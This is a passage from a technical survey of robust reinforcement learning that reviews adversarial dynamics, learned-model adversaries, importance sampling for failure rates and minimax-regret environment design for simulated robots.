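$$\Pr(s_{t+1}=s^i)\ \propto\ \exp\!\Big(-\frac{v(s^i)}{\kappa}\Big),\qquad s^1,\dots,s^N\sim\hat P(s_t,a_t,\cdot).$$

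Here κ is still the temperature, and v is a neural network's estimate of the robust value. Suppose ten draws for the delivery cart match its nominal probabilities, with seven stops on the mark, two at one metre and one at two metres. A temperature of 10 then gives probabilities of about 0.54, 0.25 and 0.21, as the full formula does.

EWoK can only pick a state from its N draws, so no outcome can become more than N times as likely as in the nominal model. This limit matters in the first experiment, where an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and slips to each side with probability 0.04. The uncertainty set has a KL radius of 0.4, which can raise the chance of a slip over the edge from 4% to about 31%. The grid is small enough to compute the true worst model. The best policy in that model keeps away from the cliff, while the best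 policy in the nominal model walks along the edge. EWoK used only five draws per step, and five draws include a 4% slip just 18% of the time, so the agent trained in a milder environment than the true worst case. It still learned nearly the same route as the worst model's best policy, but the agent's score in that milder environment would overstate its worst-case performance.

Wang, Gadot and colleagues then trained agents to balance a pole on a cart, with slight noise in the cart's position, and tested them with more noise and with different masses, pole lengths and gravity. EWoK agents scored higher than ordinary agents when these values differed from those used in training. They also scored higher than agents trained with *domain randomization*, which varies a parameter at random during training, even though those agents had practised on the parameter being changed. On a simulated two-legged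 walker, EWoK generally did better than ordinary training when the noise in the actions, the joint damping or the body's proportions changed. In the running task, it did worse than ordinary training under the nominal dynamics. Drawing more next states didn't always help, and setting the temperature too low could make the agent overcautious.

None of these experiments measures an agent's worst case. To use EWoK as a test, one would freeze the policy, learn its value function in the altered simulator, resample with the new values and repeat. This procedure is a sampled version of policy iteration, so it converges to the worst case if the values and updates are exact. With a neural network, errors in the estimated values can make the test too easy.

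The simulator must also be able to return to a state and rerun a step. Like any KL adversary, EWoK has no effect in a deterministic simulator. If the only noise is in the robot's actions, EWoK can produce an unlucky sequence of motor errors, but it can't reveal that the robot is unable to walk on ice.

The later paper *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* uses an adversarial network to approximate the temperature, which EWoK sets by hand. It also trains the agent on a collection of dynamics models, more often on those where the agent currently performs badly.

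### Pushing the robot

An older construction keeps the simulator's physics fixed and lets the adversary apply forces. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) observe in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that a modelling error acts like an extra force. High friction, for example, resembles a force at the point of contact that opposes the motion. Their method, RARL, therefore gives the adversary a bounded force on chosen parts of the body, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper. The agent and adversary see the same state and act at the same time. Training alternates between them, with one frozen while the other learns.

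The adversary chooses its push freely in each state, without seeing the agent's current action, so the resulting set is s-rectangular and therefore overly pessimistic when the real change is constant. The adversary learns to time its pushes to the agent's state, unlike a steady wind or a heavier torso. If a balancing pole is tilted, the adversary tilts it further. If the pole is upright and the cart is moving fast, it pushes in the direction of travel, so that the pole falls unless the cart speeds up. Against the hopper, it pushes horizontally while the body is in the air, then counteracts gravity and reduces friction when the foot is on the ground.

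Pinto and colleagues also trained new adversaries against frozen agents, an early version of the test described above. RARL agents did better than ordinary ones, as expected, since they had trained against similar adversaries. They also did better when torso mass and friction changed, which is more impressive because no agent had trained on those changes.

The adversary used in training is a poor test, because the agent has learned to counter it. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot walking east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and a south wind can then topple it. In the paper's experiments, new adversaries could easily exploit agents trained against a single adversary, while agents trained against a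 population held up better. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) presents QARL, a method that starts with an irrational adversary and gradually makes it more rational, so that the agent can learn the task first.

### Changing masses and friction

A parameter adversary sets physical quantities directly. The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (*RRLS*; Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) supports this for six simulated bodies, with up to three parameters each, and also includes RARL's force sets. A tester can let an adversary change the parameters during an episode, or hold them constant and run the agent at every point on a grid of parameter values.

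The ranges are very wide. For the running body HalfCheetah, friction can be from 0.25 to 10 times its reference value, and the torso's mass can be as low as 1.6% of normal. An agent that fails with an almost weightless torso hasn't shown a weakness worth worrying about. Some ranges are also slightly odd. The hopper's torso, for example, has a reference mass of 3.53, but its range stops at 3.0, so the set excludes the nominal model.

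Zouitine and colleagues trained ten agents per method and again scaled the scores so that ordinary training got 0 and M2TD3, which trains against a parameter adversary, got 1. In the worst grid setting, RARL averaged 0.33 and domain randomization 0.52. Over the whole grid, RARL averaged −0.30 and domain randomization 1.68. Compared with ordinary training, practice against pushes helped RARL agents a little in the worst setting but made them worse on average. This fits badly with the earlier mass and friction results of Pinto and colleagues, though the ranges and the underlying learning algorithm were different. The scores also varied widely between training runs, especially on the task where a humanoid has to stand up.

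The suite's results also show that scoring agents against their own adversaries is misleading. In another method, NR-MDP, the adversary blends its own action into the agent's. On HalfCheetah, NR-MDP agents scored about 10,990 against their own adversaries and RARL agents about −74. In the worst grid setting, RARL agents scored slightly higher on the scaled measure, at 0.13 compared with −0.10 for NR-MDP. Zouitine and colleagues warn against ranking the methods by the HalfCheetah scores against their own adversaries, because the two adversaries had different powers.

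### New adversaries against frozen agents

Two recent papers from overlapping teams test each trained agent by freezing it and training a new adversary against it. *UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) stabilises adversarial training by combining several *critics*, the networks that estimate future reward. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RACER, which discourages strong pushes when the agent is already close to losing control and penalises disagreement between two critics. Both papers train five agents per method and task and report the average score against the new adversaries. The adversary's maximum force is 1.0 on the walking, hopping and running bodies and 0.005 on a cart with a pole.

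The papers share two tasks and report identical scores for the older methods on them, so one table can hold both papers' results.

| Agent | Walker-Run | Cheetah-Run |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | 257.7 ± 50.3 | 268.1 ± 52.0 |
| QARL | 253.5 ± 46.6 | 292.9 ± 42.1 |
| UACER | 342.0 ± 8.5 | 312.6 ± 30.4 |
| RACER | 299.9 ± 46.7 | 310.1 ± 27.0 |
| Ordinary training (SAC), not attacked | 260.9 ± 55.8 | 275.0 ± 62.0 |

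UACER has the higher score on both tasks, though the RACER paper doesn't compare the two. UACER's largest relative advantage is on Hopper-Hop, where it scored 96.6 and no other method exceeded 15.3. The differences on Cheetah-Run are small compared with the spread, but it's hard to say how small because the UACER paper labels the figures after ± as standard errors and the RACER paper labels the same figures as standard deviations. With five agents, a standard deviation is 2.2 times the standard error.

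The test in the last row of the table lacks a result for SAC under attack. The UACER paper leaves SAC out because SAC has no adversary of its own, and the RACER paper reports SAC's score without an attack. But researchers could train an adversary against a frozen SAC agent, as Pinto and colleagues did for their ordinary agents. Without that result, the test doesn't show how much adversarial training protects an agent. RACER agents under attack outscored SAC agents that weren't attacked, so some of their advantage probably comes from performing better in general. Reporting each agent's score with and without the adversary would separate that advantage from protection against attack.

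The Cartpole-Balance experiment seems to have tested very little. In episodes of 500 steps, RACER scored 498.51 under attack and SAC scored 498.48 without one. Either the RACER agent can withstand any push of 0.005, or the adversary failed to learn an effective one.

Wu and colleagues set the force limits to challenge the agent without making its policy collapse during training. That is sensible for training, but it doesn't show what forces a real robot would meet. Pinto and colleagues had already warned that a strong enough adversary can always prevent the agent from succeeding. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some attacks make a task unsolvable even for the best policy adapted to them. It adjusts the attack strength in each state so that a set fraction of the gap between nominal and worst-case return stays achievable. Below that strength,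 a low score is more likely to reflect a weakness of the agent.

### When the adversary is too weak

A search that stops short of the agent's lowest possible score makes the agent look more robust than it is. The best evidence of how large this error can be comes from attacks that change the agent's observations instead of the dynamics, which require the same kind of search. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) tested many attackers against the same frozen agents, with the same limit on the size of the changes. An ordinary agent on HalfCheetah scored 5,917 without an attack, 5,674 under random noise, 3,447 under an attack that follows the gradient of its value estimates, and −128 under the strongest learned attacker.

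Changing only the algorithm that trains the attacker can greatly change how much the attacker lowers an agent's score. One agent, trained to act consistently under small changes in its observations, scored 4,323 on a walking task. Two kinds of attacker trained with the PPO algorithm lowered this only to 4,101 and 3,967, so a tester who had tried only PPO would have concluded that the agent was nearly immune. The same two kinds of attacker trained with SAC lowered the score to 293 and 281.

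Testing with weak attackers can also reverse the ranking that strong attackers produce. Under random noise, the ordinary HalfCheetah agent scored 5,674, while one trained against a learned attacker scored 5,103. When each faced its own strongest attacker, the ordinary agent scored −128 and the other scored 3,504.

Testers need to tune the attacker's learning settings separately for each agent. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, also attacked observations, and found that the settings that produce the strongest attacker against one agent often fail against another. Reusing them therefore biases a comparison in favour of the agents they weren't tuned on. The researchers trained 2,328 attackers against each agent, compared with the 30 to 200 typically used in earlier work.

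Suppose a single run of the search has a 20% chance of finding an agent's worst weakness. Five independent runs would all miss it 33% of the time, and twenty runs about 1% of the time. Nobody knows a single run's chance of success in advance, and it may differ between agents, so searching equally hard on each agent makes a comparison fairer but not completely fair. An agent whose weaknesses are hard for a learning algorithm to find will look better than an agent with equally bad ones that are easier to find.

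Test results should therefore report search effort alongside the score. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) uses effort as the measure of robustness, counting how many training steps an attacker needs before it can exploit the agent. For a dynamics test, the most useful report would plot the lowest score found so far against the total number of simulator steps, including those spent on tuning. If the curve is still falling at the end, the reported score is too high. A flat curve is more reassuring, though the search may be stuck. To check for that, a tester can train an agent with a known weakness, such as always falling at a certain friction, and see whether the same search finds it.

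### From adversarial samples to failure probabilities

A worst-case score doesn't say how often an agent will fail in use. On the slippery floor, the walking robot falls in 28% of its attempts when the chance of a fall on each tile is at its worst value of 0.15, but in under 10% when it is at its nominal value of 0.05. Under some conditions, though, episodes from the first floor can be used to estimate the failure rate on the second. The technique is *importance sampling*. It multiplies each episode by a weight that compares how likely its transitions are under the two models:

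$$W=\prod_t\frac{\hat P(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})}{P_{\text{adv}}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})}.$$

A fall on the first tile has weight 0.05/0.15, or 0.33. A fall on the second tile comes after one safe step, so its weight is (0.95/0.85) × (0.05/0.15), or 0.37. In the adversarial model, these falls happen in 15% and 12.75% of attempts. With unrounded weights, the total 0.15 × 0.33 + 0.1275 × 0.37 equals the nominal failure probability, 0.0975. Reweighting the same episodes also gives the failure rate for a floor with a fall probability of 0.10, which is 19%.

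Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, applied importance sampling to the conditions at the start of an episode and left the dynamics unchanged. Their agents were a simulated racing car, where each episode has a new track, and a humanoid that has to stay on its feet from varying poses. The tester first learns a function f(x) that predicts the probability of failure from starting conditions x. To find a failure quickly, the tester draws many starting conditions and runs the one with the highest prediction. To estimate the failure rate, the tester draws from a distribution q that favours risky conditions, then corrects for it:

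$$q(x)\propto p(x)\sqrt{f(x)},\qquad \hat p_{\text{fail}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i .$$

Here p(x) is the ordinary distribution of starting conditions, and cᵢ is 1 if episode i ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The square root minimises the variance when f is accurate. If one pose is a hundred times as likely to cause a fall as another, the tester oversamples it only ten times as much, because even a risky pose doesn't produce a fall every time.

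The humanoid agent failed about once in 110,000 episodes, so there were hardly any failures to learn f from. Uesato and colleagues instead learned f from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often but in related ways. This sharply reduced the number of episodes needed.

| Task | Random starts | Starts chosen with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, car | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
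| Estimate the failure rate, car | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the failure rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents. In the other two, the estimate had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. Training the humanoid took only 300,000 episodes, so a random test of the same length would still have had more than a 5% chance of finding no failures. In another experiment, random testing couldn't rank 36 of 50 humanoid agents because none of those 36 had failed. The predictor helped select an agent more than three times as reliable.

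Estimating a failure rate requires much more than finding one failure, because the estimate has to cover every kind of failure, while a search can return to the same bad pose every time. If f is far too low for some poses, the tester will rarely sample them, and a limited number of episodes will often give too low a failure rate. Uesato and colleagues argue that their predictor tends to err in the safer direction, with f too high, because it learned from weaker agents, but that wouldn't help if the final agent had developed a new way of falling.

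Importance weights can be used with EWoK but not directly with RARL's pushes. The nominal simulator has no pushes, so every episode with a push has a nominal probability of zero and therefore a weight of zero. The tester would first have to specify how likely different pushes are in use, and would have to do the same for different masses or levels of friction. With EWoK, the nominal simulator would have picked each of the N draws with probability 1/N, so the weight for a step is 1/N divided by the probability with which EWoK picked that draw. In the cart example, EWoK picks the two-metre stop with probability 0.21, so the weight is 0.1/0.21, or 0.48.

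Long episodes are harder because the weights multiply across steps. Suppose a disturbance has probability 0.05 at each step in the nominal model and 0.15 under the adversary. After 100 steps, the average squared weight is about 1,900. By a common rule of thumb, 1,900 adversarial episodes then provide about as much information about the nominal average return as one nominal episode. Andam and colleagues face the same problem when they use ordinary episodes to estimate returns under attack. They limit the problem by working with short stretches of each episode and capping some of the weights, which makes the estimates more stable but can bias them.

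For systems with a few adjustable conditions, *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) fits a fast approximation of where the system fails, uses it to choose what to simulate next, and then estimates the failure probability by importance sampling. With two conditions, it can evaluate the approximation on a 500 by 500 grid. Such a grid is impractical when a disturbance can occur at every step. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) learns a sampling distribution that depends on the current state, so it can apply disturbances mainly where they are likely to lead to failure. In four sequential systems, this method estimated failure probabilities more accurately than random testing and earlier importance-sampling methods.

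## Experiments with learned dynamics models and generated environments

An adversary that pushes a simulated robot or changes its friction needs an adjustable simulator. Often researchers have only a log of past behaviour, such as the treatments and recoveries of earlier patients or the movements of one machine on one floor. They can fit a neural network to this log to predict the next state from the current state and action. This *learned dynamics model* serves as the nominal model, and an adversary can change its predictions.

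In a simulator, the laws of physics limit the effects of changing friction or mass. A neural network has no such limits, and with the wrong weights it can predict that a robot passes through a wall. Every method therefore needs a constraint that keeps the altered predictions close to the data, and the kind of worst case a method finds depends largely on that constraint.

### Fitting the log while lowering the agent's value

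In *offline* reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed log and can't try anything out. If it trains in an ordinary learned model, it tends to find actions that the log barely covers and the model overrates. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, make the model pessimistic about such actions. They choose its weights φ to minimise

$$\lambda V^{\pi}_{\phi}-\mathbb E_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log \hat P_{\phi}(s',r\mid s,a)\big].$$

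The first term is the agent's value in the model, multiplied by a small weight λ. The second is the usual measure of how badly a model fits the log 𝒟. Training alternates between improving the agent and updating the model. To lower the value, the update uses the gradient

$$\nabla_\phi V^\pi_\phi=\mathbb E\Big[\big(r+\gamma V^\pi_\phi(s')-Q^\pi_\phi(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_\phi\log\hat P_\phi(s',r\mid s,a)\Big],$$

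where Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s. Transitions that turn out worse than expected become more likely, and better ones less likely. This is the standard way to improve a policy, with the sign reversed and the model itself as the adversary's policy.

The theory behind RAMBO uses an uncertainty set that limits the squared total variation distance from the best-fitting model, averaged over the log:

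$$\mathcal P_{\mathcal D}=\Big\{P:\ \mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\hat P(s,a,\cdot),P(s,a,\cdot))^2\big]\le\varepsilon\Big\}.$$

A limit on the average change allows large changes to state-action pairs that are rare in the log. With ε = 0.0001, an adversary that uses the whole allowance on one pair can move 0.1 of that pair's transition probability if the pair makes up 1% of the log, and all of it if the pair makes up 0.01%. Pairs that never appear in the log have no limit.

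For a suitable ε, the set contains the true model with high probability, so the minimum over the set is a lower bound on any policy's real value. The practical algorithm loses this guarantee because it uses a fixed λ instead of a limit ε, and its gradient steps may stop well above the minimum. Two things probably restrain the adversary outside the logged data. The same group of neural networks predicts transitions both inside and outside the data, and simulated episodes are short, starting from recorded states and lasting two or five steps.

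Rigter and colleagues tested RAMBO on 12 standard logs from three simulated robots, scoring each log on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100. RAMBO scored a total of 826, compared with 694 without the adversary and 773 for the best earlier method. To get the 826, they tried three settings on each log and reported the best one, and one of the three had the adversary switched off. When they picked the setting without access to the real environment, the total was 786. The adversary still seems to help, but the lead over the best earlier method shrinks to 13 points. On some logs the agent did best with no adversary. In a set of maze tasks, RAMBO totalled 67, compared with 378 for a method that uses no dynamics model.

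These experiments used the adversarial model only for training. To test a finished agent with it, one would freeze the policy and keep updating the model until the agent's value stopped falling. One would also have to hold the reward function fixed, because RAMBO's model predicts rewards as well as next states, so the adversary can lower the score without changing the dynamics. The test would show how badly the agent might do in the environment that produced the log. It would be much less useful for testing a dynamics shift, such as from a dry floor to a wet one, because a model of the wet floor fits the dry-floor log poorly and the second term of the loss pushes the adversary away from it.

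### A second model that alters the first

Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2024), in *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model*, leave the learned model p alone and train a second network, g, to alter its predictions. For each state and action, p outputs a normal distribution over the next state and reward. The second network takes this distribution as input and outputs another one. Its training minimises, in effect,

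$$D(g\,\|\,p)+\eta\,\mathbb E_{(s',r)\sim g}\big[r+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

The KL divergence has an exact formula for normal distributions, so the constraint is easy to compute. With η fixed, the radius still varies from state to state, as it does with EWoK's fixed temperature.

Suppose the spread σ of a prediction stays the same and the value changes by m per unit of distance. This adversary then shifts the prediction by ησ²m in the harmful direction. If a cart loses 5 in value for every metre it overshoots and η = 1, the shift is 5 centimetres when σ is 10 centimetres and 20 centimetres when σ is 20 centimetres. Part of σ is real randomness, but a network also predicts a large spread for a joint it fits badly. Other things being equal, the adversary therefore makes its largest changes where the model is least accurate.

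In a case study on a one-legged hopper, the second network made the torso rotate faster and slowed both the forward motion and the thigh and leg joints, which the agent needs to control the body. These changes could plausibly make the hopper fall. They were tiny, at most a few hundredths of a radian per second in the joint speeds and a few millionths of a radian in the angles. The case study used values of η between 0.01 and 0.2, but the agent trained with 0.004, so the changes it met in training were presumably even smaller.

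Agents trained this way then faced altered masses, friction and action noise in the actual simulator. They usually earned more reward than agents trained without the second network, but the evidence is weak because each method had only three training runs. Herremans and colleagues report that the results often lay between those of non-robust methods and those of RARL, which can disturb the simulator itself during training. Here too, the adversary took part only in training. A tester could instead train g against a frozen policy, with rewards fixed, and would need to report the divergence that g actually reached.

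### Adding robustness after training

Herremans and colleagues (2026) apply the adversary after training, when the agent is in use and its networks are fixed. At each step, a planner simulates possible actions up to 40 steps ahead in the learned model. After every predicted step, the adversary moves the next state a short distance in the direction that most lowers the agent's value. The planner then picks the action that does best under these disturbed predictions.

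The experiments used the hopper and a simulated reaching arm, with five trained agents for each. They varied torso mass and friction for the hopper, and damping and gear ratio for the arm, singly and in pairs. The planner reduced the loss of performance in every case. On the hopper, planning without the adversary often gave no benefit, so the adversary's disturbances mattered. On the arm, planning without the adversary accounted for a good part of the gain.

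With 20-step predictions, the hopper's planner took 0.09 to 0.15 seconds of computing time per step, depending on the hardware, but each step covers only 0.008 seconds of simulated time. The method would have to become at least ten times faster to control such a robot live.

Here the agent uses the adversary to make decisions, not as a test environment. A tester could remove the planner, keep the original policy and record where the disturbed predictions end in a fall. These predictions may not be the worst possible over several steps, because the adversary lowers the value the agent would have under normal dynamics. A state that looks harmless under normal dynamics may be the most dangerous if the disturbances continue.

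### Generating unlucky trajectories

Models that predict one step at a time feed each prediction back in as the next input, so small errors accumulate. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) instead uses a *diffusion model*, which generates a whole trajectory by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. The paper's method, AD-RRL, generates ten steps at a time and, at each stage of noise removal, shifts the trajectory slightly towards a lower predicted return.

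Their target is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of trajectories. It has a second form that looks like a robust return. With Z(τ) for the return of trajectory τ,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{w}\ \mathbb E_\tau\big[w(\tau)Z(\tau)\big],\qquad 0\le w(\tau)\le\tfrac1\alpha,\quad \mathbb E_\tau[w(\tau)]=1.$$

The adversary reweights whole trajectories and can make each one at most 1/α times as likely. On the slippery floor, the walking robot falls in 9.75% of its attempts under the nominal model. With α = 0.5, the adversary can raise this to 19.5%. If the adversary could instead double the probability of an outcome at every step, a ten-step sequence could become 1,024 times as likely. *ACReL* (2021), which trains agents against a similar adversary, argues that a budget over the whole trajectory is more plausible because it prevents the worst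 disturbance from occurring at every step.

AD-RRL enforces the budget only approximately. Foffano and colleagues derive the size of each nudge by checking the likelihood ratio at the centre of the shifted distribution, but the ratio is higher further out in the same direction. Their formula keeps the KL divergence from the unguided trajectories to at most log(1/α), but this is an average over trajectories, so individual ones can exceed the limit.

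On a two-legged walker with unchanged physics, AD-RRL agents averaged 4,358, while agents trained with PolyGRAD, the same kind of diffusion model without the adversary, averaged 3,489. On the hopper, the two methods scored about the same, at 3,280 and 3,347 respectively. When Foffano and colleagues varied mass, friction, gravity and motor strength in the simulator, AD-RRL matched or beat the other methods in most settings. The comparison with M2TD3, a leading robust method, is unreliable because M2TD3 scored only 362 on the unaltered hopper and had evidently failed to learn the task. Given twice as much data, M2TD3 did better than AD-RRL on the walker under altered physics. AD-RRL also took almost four days to train on a cluster, while M2TD3 took a few hours on a laptop.

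AD-RRL's performance dropped under some extreme changes. Foffano and colleagues suggest that their generator produces trajectories that are difficult but still plausible under the original dynamics, so the agent rarely encounters anything like a drastically heavier body. This fits the mathematics, since reweighting, like a KL set, can't add events that have zero probability under the model.

Foffano and colleagues used the generated trajectories only for training. Testing with them would be awkward because the diffusion model, guided by the policy, generates the agent's actions along with the states. The agent doesn't choose these actions itself, so a tester would have to check that the policy would have chosen them. The trajectories would also have to be longer to show failures that take more than ten steps to develop.

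### Generating objects and scenes

In *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, Ren and Majumdar (2021) use an adversary to design objects and images, and a simulator to compute the physics. Their method, DRAGEN, starts from a collection of examples, such as 3D models of household objects. Two networks learn to compress each example into a short list of numbers and rebuild the example from the list. The possible lists form a *latent space*, where a small move tends to produce a realistic variation of an example, such as a mug with a narrower opening.

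Another network predicts the agent's cost C̃(z) from a point z in this space. Starting from a known example z₀, the adversary looks for a nearby point with a higher predicted cost:

$$\max_z\ \tilde C(z)-\lambda\,\|z-z_0\|.$$

The penalty on distance replaces a Wasserstein limit around the original collection. This limit is meaningful only if distance reflects difficulty, so DRAGEN also restricts how steeply the predicted cost can change from one point to the next. In practice, the search stops once the predicted cost has risen by 20% of its range over the collection, so this rule, rather than a chosen radius, determines how far an object moves. DRAGEN then adds the new objects to the collection, retrains the agent and repeats the process for 30 rounds.

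In the main experiment, a robot arm had to pick up objects after seeing them from above. Ren and Majumdar trained on 255 objects and tested in simulation on 205 others. They also tested three of the ten agents trained with each method on a real arm, each with 40 everyday objects.

| Objects added during training | Success on new objects, one simulated test | Real objects grasped, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
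| DRAGEN | 87.7% | 39, 39, 38 |
| Random combinations of simple shapes | 81.4% | 36, 36, 36 |
| EGAD, an existing set of varied shapes | 83.1% | 37, 36, 36 |
| None | 74.8% | 34, 34, 33 |

In the real-world test, the gain over the other two sources of extra objects is two or three objects out of 40. All the agents were tested on the same 40 objects, so one or two awkward shapes could explain much of the gain, but the ranking matches the one in the simulated test.

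A second task shows that the search itself improves performance. A pendulum with a camera had to swing upright using its view of a handwritten digit in the background. For the digit 6, DRAGEN scored 0.842 on unfamiliar handwriting, while random moves of about the same size in the latent space scored 0.755. Changing the background affects only what the agent sees, so this task tested observation shift and did not test changes in dynamics.

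DRAGEN changes the dynamics of the grasping task only through the object's shape, which affects how the object slips between the fingers and stays the same for the whole attempt. Every contact is therefore consistent with a single object, whereas an adversary that alters next-state predictions can make a mug behave as if it were narrow at one moment and wide at the next. However, an adversary that can only redesign objects cannot expose failures caused by a weakened motor. The choice of objective matters too. *Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models* also describes a generator of environments but guides it by regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best achievable one.

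DRAGEN also used its generated objects only for training and tested on held-out and real ones. The results show that practice on generated objects helps with ordinary ones, but not that an agent that drops a generated mug would drop a real mug of that shape. To find out, a tester could freeze the agent, search in simulation for objects it drops, 3D-print a sample of them, and repeat the grasps.

### Failures that exist only in the model

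An agent can fail in a learned model because the model is wrong, and an adversary that searches for low values will tend to find the model's mistakes. The lowest of many imperfect predictions is usually too low, as is the lowest of many noisy simulator scores. Running fresh episodes corrects this bias in a simulator but not in a learned model, because the model's errors are the same in every episode.

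Experiments by Herremans and colleagues (2026) show that such errors can hurt performance. Their method stops a simulated rollout wherever the learned model seems unreliable. When they removed this safeguard on the reaching arm, the planner did worse than the original agent alone. The result doesn't isolate the adversary's effect, because the planner was also changing the agent's actions and may have found ones that the model overrated.

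Their safeguard is an *ensemble*, a group of models trained on different resamplings of the same data. The rollout stops when any two models' predictions differ by more than a threshold. Herremans and colleagues tuned the threshold by hand to 5.0 for the hopper and 0.05 for the arm, so there is no standard value. Rigter and colleagues avoid relying on uncertainty estimates because these can be unreliable for neural networks. Ensembles are good at detecting where data is sparse, but all the models can share a mistake. If every recorded episode took place on a dry floor, the models may agree about how the robot moves and all be wrong on a wet floor.

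Stopping a rollout also hides what would have happened next. A tester who uses an ensemble should report how many rollouts were cut short, since an agent that often reaches unreliable regions is tested for fewer steps. Model errors build up over long rollouts even without an adversary. On the hopper they grew explosively beyond about 70 steps, while a full episode can last 1,000. Many short rollouts from recorded states are safer than a few long ones, but the score then depends on an estimate of what happens after the last step.

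Limits on likelihood or KL divergence keep the adversary close to the learned model, which doesn't help where the learned model is wrong. A better check compares the nominal and adversarial models on recorded transitions that were not used to train either one. If the adversarial model's log-likelihood is lower by an average of 0.001 per transition, the difference over 100,000 independent transitions is 100, which makes the data e¹⁰⁰ times less likely under the adversarial model. So even a small average gap can rule out a model as an explanation of the recorded data. This check is much less useful for a dynamics shift, because a model of changed conditions should fit the old data badly whether or not the change is physically possible.

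The most convincing check is to replay the failure in a simulator that the tester trusts. The tester sets the simulator to a state shortly before the failure and looks for a physical change, such as lower friction or a push, that produces the altered next state. The agent then continues under that change. If no reasonable change reproduces the step, or the agent recovers, the failure probably came from the learned model. DRAGEN includes part of this check because it uses a simulator to measure the agent's true cost on the generated objects, which exposes mistakes in the cost predictor.

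Learned models are most useful where nobody has a good simulator, so this check is often unavailable when a tester most needs it. With even a rough simulator, a tester may be able to dismiss failures that involve impossible movements. *Hybrid Cross-Domain Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Van et al., 2025) combines an imperfect simulator with logged data. Its method, HYDRO, measures the performance gap between the simulator and worst-case models, and filters out simulator samples that seem unreliable. The paper uses HYDRO for training, but a tester could use a similar comparison to decide which failures to test on the real system.

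A tester can also measure how reliable the procedure is by trying it on a system that has a good simulator. The tester would record a log in the simulator, train the learned model and its adversary on that log alone, and then replay the resulting failures in the simulator. If 30 out of 100 recur, the learned model is useful for finding candidate failures, but the agent's score in it is not an estimate of the worst case. The same rate would apply to a system without a simulator only if that system's log covered the agent's behaviour about equally well.

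## Experiments that select environments by regret instead of lowest return

An adversary that gains whatever the agent loses can easily win by making the task impossible. If it can place walls in a maze, it can wall off the goal. Good and bad agents then get the same score, so a tester can't use the environment to tell them apart, and a developer can't use it to find out what to fix.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes, using an adversary that stored the mazes with the lowest returns. Under most training conditions, the mouse had no route to the cheese in about 80% of the stored mazes, compared with at most 18% of the mazes the generator normally produced. Agents trained this way didn't learn to do well in any maze.

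### A jammed door and an oily floor

The robot in the earlier example always walks across two slippery tiles to a door. In this version, oil may raise the chance of a fall on each tile to 0.5, or the door may be jammed. The table compares the robot's return with the best return any policy could get in the same environment.

| Environment | Always walk | Best possible | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | 0.812 | 0.812 | 0 |
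| Oily floor | 0.225 | 0.744 | 0.519 |
| Jammed door | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the *regret*,

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,P)=\max_{\pi'}R(\pi',P)-R(\pi,P).$$

A search for the lowest return picks the jammed door, even though the robot did nothing wrong there. Searching for the highest regret instead leads to the oily floor, where creeping would have more than tripled the robot's return.

The same substitution works for training. *Minimax regret* looks for the policy whose largest regret over the set is smallest:

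$$\min_\pi\ \max_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \mathrm{Regret}(\pi,P).$$

When the set includes the jammed door, every policy has a worst-case return of zero, so robust training doesn't distinguish between them. Minimax regret ranks creeping above walking because creeping has a lower maximum regret, 0.068, which occurs on the dry floor.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, prove that every minimax regret policy succeeds wherever success is possible, provided two conditions hold. Some policy must be able to do this, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the spread of returns within either group. Failing in a solvable environment then gives a regret of at least the gap, while the policy that succeeds wherever possible always has a smaller regret. Maximising the lowest return does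 not guarantee this. In one of their examples, policy A gets a return of 0 in both of two environments, while policy B gets 100 in one and −1 in the other. The lowest-return criterion selects A, which never succeeds.

### Training a designer and a second agent

Regret is harder to compute than return because it requires the best policy for every candidate environment. Dennis and colleagues replace that policy with a second learning agent. Their method, PAIRED, works as follows in a maze:

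1. A designer network builds a maze on a grid of 13 by 13 squares. It places the agent, the goal and up to 50 blocks.
2. The tested agent and the second agent each attempt the maze several times, seeing only the squares near them.
3. The program estimates the regret as the second agent's best return minus the tested agent's average return.
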